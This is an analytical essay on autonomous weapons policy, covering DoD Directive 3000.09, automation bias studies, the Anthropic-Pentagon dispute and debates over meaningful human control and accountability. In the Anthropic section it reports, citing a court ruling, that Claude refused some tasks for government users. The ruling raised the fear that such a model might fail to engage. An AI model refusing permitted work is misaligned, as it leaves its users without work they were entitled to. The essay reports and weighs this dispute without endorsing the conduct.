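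But expertise doesn't fully protect people against bad advice. Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder with pilots dealing with ice building up on their aircraft in flight. Pilots who had a computer's advice did better than pilots without it when the advice was accurate, but worse when it was wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from an aviation case study that the design of an interface can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users.

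Training can also teach people to trust a machine too much, as the Army's training did with Patriot crews. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures can have a similar effect. If an organisation tells staff to rely on software more than its accuracy justifies, they may do so without any bias of their own. The cadets had no such instructions. They were filling in a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, and no superior was questioning them about a short target list.

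These experiments also did not reproduce the pattern of errors that real crews face. Horowitz and Kahn's advisers were wrong about half the time, which gave people many chances to become suspicious. No army would knowingly keep a system that inaccurate, so a crew is more likely to work for months with one that is nearly always right, and then have a few seconds to recognise a mistake.

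## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The main rule on autonomous weapons for American forces is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal policy for the armed services and the Pentagon's offices. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a weapon can meet that requirement with nobody in the loop.

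### The version in force in December 2026

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version of the rule on 21 November 2012, eight weeks before Singer and Wright asked President Obama for a public doctrine. The current version replaced it on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. He gave the defence secretary until 3 September and asked for annual reviews after that.

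No news report had announced a new version by early December, so the 2023 text was probably still in force, though the Pentagon does not publicise every change. In April it quietly revised its doctrine on choosing targets, which Bloomberg revealed in a report that NDTV also ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new doctrine describes a move from human-in-the-loop systems to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that future wars may be fast enough to require completely autonomous systems, and that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which may be current practice, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't require it.

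People outside the Pentagon disagree about what the next version should contain. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump's order. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that updating the definitions would be enough.

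CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a bigger change. Software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would itself count as a weapon system, which could bring systems like Maven under the directive. At Minab the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen, so the present rules on target selection by weapons hardly applied. A review of Maven would not have corrected the old database entry, but reviewers might have asked whether the software warned its users about outdated records.

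Congress may also intervene. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027.

Meanwhile Hegseth is reorganising the forces that would use these weapons. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems, though MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that it will not exist for another year. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders issued a memo with near-term deadlines two months after the announcement.

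### Three categories of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software may find and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer the weapon. This is a human-in-the-loop weapon.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself, but an operator can step in and stop it before it does unacceptable damage. This is a human-on-the-loop weapon.
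- An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The category includes supervised weapons as well as those that nobody can stop.

The phrase "specific target groups" is as ambiguous as the similar wording in the Geneva draft. If all the launchers in a valley count as a specific group, a drone that searches the valley for them is classified as semi-autonomous, and the strictest part of the directive does not apply to it.

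The directive does not cover some weapons, including mines and cyber weapons, so it applies to only the first of Singer and Wright's two examples. A new cyber weapon like Stuxnet could select its targets without review under the directive.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive does not require a person in the loop. It defines a kind of weapon that operates "without further intervention by an operator", regulates it, and allows it with the right approvals. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the aircraft experiments, was in charge of the policy at the Pentagon when the 2023 version came out. "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," he told reporters, according to Breaking Defense.

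The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that human judgement here means people taking part in deciding "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", not manually controlling the weapon. A commander who chooses the weapon, the area and the time has exercised judgement in this sense, even if nobody ever looks at the target that is hit. American officials think the "appropriate" amount of judgement differs from one weapon and situation to another.

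The directive does contain firmer requirements. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request operator input before continuing. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The aim is to prevent "unintended engagements", which the 2012 version defined as damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. FAS noted that the possible causes in that version included jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations as well as machine faults.

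### The senior review

Every American weapon goes through testing and a legal review. An autonomous weapon also needs the approval of senior officials, twice, unless an exemption applies:

1. Early research. The directive does not cover basic science and technology work, so a laboratory can try out ideas before it asks anyone for approval.
2. Approval to develop. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, examine the design. They ask whether it leaves room for human judgement, whether the weapon will keep to its limits of time and area, how it could fail, and how the developers will test it. Lawyers give a preliminary opinion.
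3. Development and testing.
4. Approval to field. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials look at the test results, the training, the instructions for use and whether operators can understand the controls. Lawyers review the weapon again.
5. Use. Commanders and operators must employ the weapon "with appropriate care" and under the law of war and the rules of engagement, as Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported. The senior officials do not approve individual attacks.

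Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the two senior approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle or ship against attacks that come too fast or in too great numbers, provided they target objects and not people
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming

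The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need". The directive sets no threshold for urgency. The public can't tell how strict the officials are, because the Pentagon has said little about which weapons they have examined, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

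### What changed between 2012 and 2023

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Name for on-the-loop weapons | Human-supervised | Operator-supervised |
| Officials who approve | Heads of policy and acquisition, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Heads of policy and of research (later acquisition), vice chairman |
| What an exempt supervised defence may protect | Crewed bases and platforms | Also deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
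| What it may target | Anything except people | Objects ("materiel") |
| Rules specific to AI | None | Must follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI |
| Advice to the reviewers | No standing group | A working group of officials from several offices |

Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and said the Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. He was mostly right. The directive defines an operator as a person, so the switch from "human operator" to "operator" changes nothing, though it looks alarming.

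The exemption for uncrewed vessels matters more. Sailors on a cruiser have good reason to watch their own missile defence closely, and they can see and hear some of what is happening around them. The supervisor of an uncrewed boat may be far away and dependent on a radio link, like the pilot of a drone in Ukraine. If the link fails, the supervisor can no longer intervene, even though the weapon is officially on-the-loop.

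### Three weapons under the directive

A drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous if its pilot has selected a particular truck, so it needs no senior review. It would still be exempt if a jammer cut the link for the last 500 metres, as long as the drone continued to the same truck or abandoned the attack. If an update let it look for another truck after losing the first, it would have an autonomous mode and would no longer be exempt from review.

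A ship's missile defence in its most automatic setting is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It is exempt from senior review because it protects a crewed ship from attacks that leave little time to respond, and because its intended targets are objects rather than people. The exemption depends on the weapon's purpose, so a defence that sometimes mistakes a friendly jet for a missile still qualifies, although testers and lawyers should want to know how often that happens.

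The third weapon is a drone that searches an area for military vehicles and attacks the first one it finds. A commander chooses the area and the kind of vehicle, and the drone selects the individual vehicle to attack. No exemption from the review applies, because the drone uses lethal force and isn't defending anything. Adding a video link and a stop button would make it a supervised weapon, but it would still need the review, since the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. If the drone had to wait for a person to approve each target, it would be semi-autonomous.

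The officials could approve the search drone, but the directive gives no maximum error rate, so they would have to decide for themselves what rate is acceptable. In the earlier example, the same detector was usually wrong on the country road and almost always right on the supply track at the front. Officials who saw such figures might approve the drone for the track and forbid it on the road.

### The case for a flexible standard

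Supporters of the American standard argue that people exercise judgement long before a weapon fires. Engineers decide what it can recognise, testers decide whether it works well enough, planners choose where to send it, and commanders give the orders. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the U.S. Army War College, argues that the department "must not fixate" on what an operator can do after activation and should consider judgement throughout the engagement.

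This fits much of the evidence. Rogers made the final decision aboard the *Vincennes* and shot down an airliner, whereas better criteria written months earlier might have saved the Tornado. The first case would have met a rule that only required a person to make the decision to fire, and such a rule would not have addressed the main problem in the second.

Supporters also point out that an enemy can jam the link to a drone that needs approval for each attack, which stops it from attacking. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula contends that responsible design and suitable control measures will let autonomous weapons "enhance the ethical use of force". He considers bans and heavy regulation counterproductive. Whether he is right depends on the control measures. The Molniya that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia also kept working without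 a link, but it apparently had no check for civilians.

### Whether anyone could fail the standard

Critics object that nobody can say when judgement was inadequate. For example, two commanders might have the same search drone. One studies a military track for an hour, sees no civilian traffic, and sends the drone there for 20 minutes. The other draws a circle around a market town and lets the drone search there for six hours. Both have decided how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The second has probably broken the law of war, but the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not help to show it, because the directive sets no minimum for time, information or power to intervene.

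Defenders of the directive can reply that a single minimum would be wrong for most weapons. Twenty seconds may be enough to check a fast ballistic track but far too little to decide whether a man is a militant. They can add that the senior review turns the vague phrase into specific conditions for each weapon, and that the law of war applies regardless of the directive.

The first reply is a good argument against a single number for all weapons, but it doesn't rule out different numbers for different weapons. The second would be stronger if outsiders could see the conditions. When courts apply a vague standard such as "reasonable care", they publish their decisions, and people gradually learn what it requires, but the Pentagon's reviewers don't publish theirs. They could state for each type of weapon the largest search area, the longest flight, the permitted targets and the highest tolerable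 rate of false alarms. Commanders would then know when they had exceeded those limits, even with nobody in the loop.

Some people who accept the directive's approach want it to be more precise. Deveraux asks the department to define appropriate judgement clearly. CNAS (2021) proposes seven principles to build on the directive and preserve human judgement and responsibility.

Another objection is that the directive allows machines to take over roles that rested on human judgement. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics wrongly imagine that a weapon "decides" to kill as a person would. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that a machine can take over such a role without deciding anything in the human sense. An officer who used to judge whether to attack a particular truck now judges whether a drone may go and look for trucks, which involves no assessment of any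 particular truck.

### A platoon leader's mistake

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), published on 2 October by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues for human judgement using a case in which Ramos's own judgement failed. In August 2009 he led a platoon of Rangers, elite U.S. infantry, in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

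He thinks that software which compared the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the sky and the open ocean, which are relatively uncluttered. In a ruined street, a crouching child may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers weigh context and behaviour to tell these apart, whereas "AI computes; it does not judge". He thinks more data will not enable it to judge.

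The story only weakly supports this conclusion. A trained officer close to the target, who had several sources that agreed, made the same kind of mistake as the captain at Uruzgan, and the story doesn't show that software would have done worse. His claim that AI can never replace human judgement here is also a prediction about a technology that is changing quickly.

His distinction between surroundings is more persuasive. It fits the example of the country road and the supply track, and testers can check it. The directive partly reflects this distinction by exempting missile defence from review and requiring review for most other autonomous weapons. It does not guarantee what Ramos wants, because the officials could approve a robot that selects human targets in a city.

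### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each demanded

The companies that supply the software can also set limits. Early in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running in classified military systems, refused to drop its restrictions against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The company said that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that the surveillance would violate fundamental rights, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

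The dispute then moved to the courts:

- February. Anthropic rejects Hegseth's demand to remove the limits.
- March. Hegseth designates the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. Military contractors may no longer use its products in their work for the Pentagon.
- 27 August. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco strikes down one designation. She finds that the government wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.
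- 25 September. An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one.
- 13 October. Anthropic asks the full appeals court to hear the case again, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.
- 18 November. The government asks the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports.

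Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had become public by early December, so the second designation still stood.

The majority in the September ruling worried about reliability. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Claude had refused some tasks for government users, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had written the law against threats such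 as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds two details that somewhat weaken the majority's case. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, and Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. The court still found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

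### A supplier's terms as a limit on weapons

Anthropic's terms were stricter than the Pentagon's rule. The directive allows officials to approve a fully autonomous weapon, and "any lawful use" would then include it. Anthropic's contract would have kept Claude out of that weapon even if the reviewing officials approved it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, would be one of those officials. He welcomed the September ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

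Michael has a point about accountability. Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and a soldier under attack needs to know what the software will do. But a supplier may know better than its customer how a model fails, and manufacturers of other products also refuse to sell them for uses they consider unsafe. Tests could measure both the failure Anthropic feared, that a weapon would attack when it shouldn't, and the one the Pentagon feared, that it would not attack when it should.

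A supplier can enforce its limit by going to court over a breach of contract, usually after the event, or by training the model to refuse. The model would refuse during the operation, but people at the company would have decided months earlier what it should refuse. Like the people who wrote the Patriot criteria, they would have had to imagine the situation in advance.

Contract terms are a weak safeguard because they bind one supplier and last only as long as the customer accepts them. Trump's June memorandum weakens them further. It orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the order applies to companies with a "repeated pattern of conduct" against the policy, and that waivers last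 at most a year. If the Pentagon replaces Claude with a model whose supplier accepts any lawful use, the contractual restriction on fully autonomous weapons no longer applies, and the only limits left are the law of war and whatever the revised directive requires.

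## Meaningful human control: the proposal and its critics

The Pentagon's rule requires "appropriate" human judgement and leaves officials to decide how much that is. Campaigners wanted a standard that a weapon could clearly fail. In 2013 Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament group, urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons and coined the phrase "meaningful human control". According to Wood, Moyes thought efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons should centre on a robust definition of such control "over individual attacks".

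The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude nominal control, such as that of someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. But Article 36 only briefly explained what would make control meaningful, and five years later designers still had no detailed theory to use. Even so, arms-control groups, armed forces and some defenders of autonomous weapons adopted the phrase, and researchers now apply it to medicine and driverless cars. Its vagueness probably helped it spread, since people who disagreed about the weapons could all agree with the phrase.

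### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory of meaningful human control with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, including plain facts such as whether an object is a tank. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of them.

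For example, a commander might send a drone to destroy army trucks because they carry ammunition to the front. Soldiers then unload one truck and fill it with wounded men, whom the law protects once they are out of the fight. The commander's reason for attacking no longer applies to this truck, so a drone that satisfies the tracking condition would not attack it, even if the truck still matches its target description.

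Suppose the commander believed that the drone could recognise wounded soldiers. The engineers knew it couldn't, but didn't know that anyone would send it somewhere trucks carry the wounded. Each of them approved a step, but nobody understood both the machine and the situation, so the tracing condition fails too.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would probably fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything morally relevant around them. Wood objects that this argument would count against ordinary weapons too, since bullets don't respond to reasons. He argues that no rule of international law requires a weapon to do so. In his view, a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun but uses it with gross negligence.

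Wood is right about the weapon taken alone, but the tracking condition makes more sense when applied to the whole arrangement of people and machines. In that case, the length of the delay between the human decision and the strike matters. A bullet flies for about a second, so the shooter's reasons seldom become outdated before it hits. The reasons for launching a drone are much more likely to become outdated if it searches for an hour.

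### One hour in a 10-kilometre square

A hypothetical mission makes the competing positions easier to compare. A commander sends a drone with four small missiles to attack enemy army trucks in a 10 km by 10 km area for one hour. Reconnaissance just before the launch shows five trucks and no civilians. Forty minutes later, one truck stops by the road with a puncture, and a family in a van pulls up beside it to help.

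The drone's operator might have to approve each shot, might have ten seconds to veto it, or might have no part in the mission after launch.

| | Last human judgement about this truck | When the van arrives | If the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The operator's, seconds before the shot | The operator can wait until it leaves | The drone does not attack |
| Veto | The operator's, if ten seconds are enough | The operator must notice the van and stop the shot | The drone attacks, unless it has a fail-safe |
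| Neither | None; the commander chose only a kind of target | The drone attacks, unless its software checks for bystanders | The drone attacks |

The arrangement in the first row seems safest for the family if the operator looks properly. It is also the only one in which jamming always saves the trucks.

### The case for approving each attack

The legal argument begins with proportionality. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out that there is no fixed rate for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. Destroying a truck full of ammunition on the eve of a battle may justify a risk to civilians that destroying the same truck, empty, the day after would not. Whether an object is a lawful target can also change.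 The law allows attacks on objects whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a house occupied by soldiers stops being a target when they leave.

The law also places its duties on people. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must take precautions, and must cancel or suspend it if they learn that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. A drone has no legal duties, so it breaks no rule if it detects the van and attacks anyway. A person may have broken one, depending on what that person could have known and done.

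There is also a moral argument that taking responsibility for a killing involves giving reasons that other people can examine and dispute. An investigator can ask an operator why they chose to hit a truck with a van beside it. The drone's log might contain only a label and a score of 0.91, which record how the shot came about but do not justify it. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, held that a human being "should decide afresh" each time force is used.

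The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, turned these arguments into three demands, quoted in Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. A person must have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate on the target, and a quick way to abort the attack. On the mission, requiring a person's approval could meet all three demands if the camera shows enough of the road. A ten-second veto would probably not allow enough time to deliberate. If the person can neither approve nor veto the strike, there is no human control to assess after launch.

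Some lawyers and engineers reply that these are limits of present technology. A better drone could count the people near a truck and hold fire if there were more than a set number. Commanders already use such numbers, as the Israeli thresholds in Gaza show. But someone still has to pick the number, and a limit of two bystanders is too strict for some trucks and far too lax for others. Boulanin and colleagues accept statistical tools as an aid to the judgement but not as a replacement for it.

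Approval also has to be more than a formality. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if a person only rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, the weapon is an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. The Israeli officer who checked only for a male voice is a good example of rubber-stamping, though he was approving a name on a list.

### What counts as one attack

Moyes asked for control over "individual attacks", so what he asked for depends heavily on what counts as one attack. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", which does not settle whether the drone's hour is one attack or up to four.

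On one interpretation, an attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Striking each truck would then be a separate attack, and control over individual attacks would require a judgement about each truck. Boulanin and colleagues say the attack starts earlier, at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target description is in direct danger. They borrow the idea from a 1982 survey of military lawyers about mines, in which the general feeling was that an attack occurs once a mine directly endangers someone, even before anyone steps on it.

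Wood also favours a broad reading, because the legal term can cover a larger concerted operation. He argues that requiring a separate human judgement for every strike would forbid missile defences that armies have used for decades, and perhaps shells that scatter several warheads. He calls such a rule a ban in disguise. Human Rights Watch has said that only a ban can guarantee the control it wants.

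The broad reading seems to suit a commander who wants to judge only once, but if the whole hour is one attack, his duty to suspend it also lasts the whole hour. He must act if a scout radios at minute 30 that refugees are on the road, which he can do only if he has a communications link to the weapon. If he has none, the question is whether he should have launched a weapon he couldn't recall.

The broad reading can also hide a bad strike among good ones. If the drone destroys four trucks and kills three civilians, all of them in the van, the deaths may look proportionate to a lawyer who weighs the mission as a whole, but not to one who weighs them against the single truck with a flat tyre. The label therefore matters less than a rule that anyone who can still distinguish the strikes must judge them separately, and anyone who gives up that ability must have a good reason.

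### How long the commander's judgement stays valid

When the commander launches the drone, his judgement depends on the road being empty. Boulanin and colleagues consider it fundamental to the attack's lawfulness that such assumptions remain valid. They may remain valid for a long time if the target is a warship or an incoming missile, which are military by nature, but for a bridge, a house or a truck, they depend on what people are doing there.

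A rough calculation shows how fast they can expire. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the square at random, two an hour on average. The chance that at least one has entered after *t* hours is 1 − e^(−2*t*). A square 1 km on each side has a boundary a tenth as long, so if traffic is spread evenly, only 0.2 vehicles an hour will enter it on average.

| Time since the last look | 10 km square | 1 km square |
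|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15% | 2% |
| 15 minutes | 39% | 5% |
| 60 minutes | 86% | 18% |

A commander who accepts a 5 percent chance that the road is no longer empty can rely on his judgement for about a minute and a half in the large square and for 15 minutes in the small one. That chance depends on the entry rate multiplied by the time, so a smaller area allows a longer mission. An arriving vehicle is in danger only if it comes close to a truck or the detector mistakes it for one. Still, on this road a judgement made at launch is mostly guesswork by the end of the hour.

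In their report for SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues describe the problem as distance "in time, space and understanding" between the decision to use force and its consequences. Singer and Wright had named the first two in 2013, but the report uses "space" more narrowly, mainly to mean that the user does not know where in the area the force will land. It treats the physical remoteness of a drone crew in Nevada separately. Distance in understanding means that the user also does not know exactly what the weapon will hit or what will be around it. More time and a larger area usually increase this distance, and software that nobody can explain adds to it from the start.

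Distance in understanding explains cases that the other two do not. The captain at Uruzgan was fairly close to the convoy and ordered the strike shortly before it happened, but he misunderstood who was in the vehicles. Someone who fires a missile at a warship an hour's flight away may understand the result better than the captain did.

### Control exercised earlier

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied how armed forces choose targets, objected that many in the debate picture a lone operator deciding whether to fire. In practice, many people share control, and they exercise much of it during planning. A pilot sent to bomb a depot may see only cloud, and relies on the people who examined and approved the target earlier. If that counts as human control over a conventional bomb, requiring the last person in the chain to judge every target personally would hold autonomous weapons to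 a stricter standard than conventional ones.

Her description of military practice is hard to fault, but shared control is not necessarily good control. At Minab, analysts, lawyers and commanders all had a part, and every stage relied on the same old entry. The pilot also attacks a depot that people have already examined, but nobody has examined the truck that the drone will find at minute 40. Boulanin and colleagues accept that control is spread along the chain but insist that decisions at earlier stages cannot replace measures at the point of use.

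The report groups the available measures under three headings. Users can limit the weapon by restricting its targets, area and time, or making it shut down when it leaves its boundaries. They can control the surroundings, for instance with barriers, warnings or an exclusion zone for shipping. They can also supervise the weapon. According to the report, all three will probably be necessary in most circumstances, with some form of supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings.

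The report cites a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, under which supervision takes one person per vehicle, one per payload (such as a camera or a weapon), and one safety officer for the whole group. A drone with a single payload therefore needs three people, and ten such drones need 21. The 64 interceptors of the Ukrainian ALITA system would need 129, but its developers plan for two. Nobody has shown that the formula suits interceptors, but it helps explain why armies are tempted to do without supervisors.

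Wood argues that they sometimes can. He borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He says that meaningful control only requires people to be in the policy loop.

One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are asleep and tanks may still be moving. They can add a camera and require all the sensors to agree, or switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where even a tank barely registers. Each choice narrows what the weapon might do. If a soldier wants every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed and understands the weapon well enough to foresee the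 result, Wood calls the weapon a "will-extending" system and considers it under the soldier's control even if nobody can recall it.

He contrasts this with "will-offloading", in which people let a machine form their intentions for them. His main example is the decision-support system, where an officer who defers to a recommended target still approves the strike but has stopped making choices. By this standard, Lavender with a 20-second approval could be under less human control than an anti-tank weapon that nobody can stop.

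That comparison is the best part of Wood's argument, because it explains how a person can be in the loop and decide almost nothing. His idea of control is weaker because it excludes so little. If the user knows that the weapon may hit a bulldozer and it does, Wood says that the strike was still under meaningful human control. The user did choose to take that risk. But by the same reasoning, a commander who sent the same weapon to a building site at noon would also have control, and would just be using the weapon badly. Almost all the protection for civilians then comes from the user's competence and precautions, and requiring meaningful human control adds little to requiring that a competent person launch the weapon.

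Wood also compares autonomous weapons with anti-tank mines and long-range artillery, which armies use without seeing each victim. But a shell lands within minutes, and mines are an awkward precedent because, as Boulanin and colleagues note, the fences and warning signs meant to control anti-personnel mines protected civilians so poorly that a treaty banned those mines in 1997. Wood says that precautions must grow with the distance in space and time. On the mission, that would mean a much smaller square, a shorter flight, a road closed to civilians, or software that aborts when a second vehicle is close. The uncontrolled hour isn't acceptable as described, but it might be with several of these precautions in place.

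### Whether a machine could obey the law better

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known case for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that robots can be built without the fear, anger and frustration that cloud soldiers' judgement. They also have no need to protect themselves, so they can hold fire until the target is more certain. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, believed a missile was coming straight at them. Arkin proposed storing the laws of war in the robot as permanent constraints that nobody could change without special authorisation from two people.

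Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does what he has decided to do. He says that real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, and that training helps less than people hope. He cites a 1993 experiment in which officers trained in a warship's air defence assessed approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. They gave too little weight to how common each kind of aircraft was and how reliable their sources were, and they remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusion. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees. Heller also quotes an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Another estimate puts the share for Afghanistan at 50 percent.

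He concludes that control during combat puts the human choice at the worst possible moment. He prefers what Mary Cummings, who ran the Tomahawk experiments, calls "meaningful human certification". People would select a lawful target or class of targets beforehand, when they are rested, not under fire and have time to argue. They would also establish then that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could.

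The evidence about how people perform is strong, and much of what happened at Uruzgan and aboard the *Vincennes* fits it. But that evidence does not show how well machines perform. Heller forecasts that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers do. This may well come true sooner for some tasks, such as telling a tank from a car, than for others.

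Calm decisions also go wrong. Whoever wrote the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles presumably did so at a desk, but the criteria also fitted a British aircraft on its way home. Planners had years to recheck the school in Minab. People who decide early are less likely to panic, but they know less about conditions on the day. Testers could certify that the drone on the mission mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for an army truck, but they could not rule out a family stopping to help with a puncture.

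Certification and approval serve different purposes, so an army could require both. It would have to choose between them only if the communications link failed or targets arrived too fast for anyone to look at them, and five trucks in an hour is slow enough for a person to look at each one.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the drone operates without a link and kills the family. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could be held responsible if the machine were sufficiently autonomous. The programmer could not predict what it would do, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such a machine would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. His argument was about future machines. He thought the autonomous weapons of the time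 were comparable to other long-range weapons, for which the person who fires them is responsible.

Heller replies that an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists with human soldiers. If a gust of wind carries bombs into a village, the bombardier has committed no war crime. A soldier who fires on an ambulance because he honestly mistakes it for a tank has not committed one either, even if the mistake was grossly negligent, because war crimes require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. His commander is not liable either, because commanders are liable for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, and the soldier committed no crime.

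He also does not think it is a problem that many people are involved in developing and using the weapon. In his example, a machine mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know this could happen, but the programmer who tested it did, and could be guilty of aiding the crime. The more people take part, the more likely it is that one of them knew about the flaw. But the knowledge can also be divided among them, as with the commander and the engineers in the example of the wounded soldiers, and if nobody knew enough to be reckless, nobody is guilty.

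Heller treats one difference between the two gaps too lightly. An honest mistake is usually made by one soldier, while a flaw in a detector is present in every drone that runs the same software. He does say that an operator who keeps using a weapon after it has misbehaved can hardly plead ignorance, but that applies only if the operator finds out. A single-use drone without a link destroys its records, so each user could remain honestly ignorant while the same flaw killed people all along the front. An army could reduce the problem by making drones store or transmit what they detected and by treating a failure to investigate as a fault in itself.

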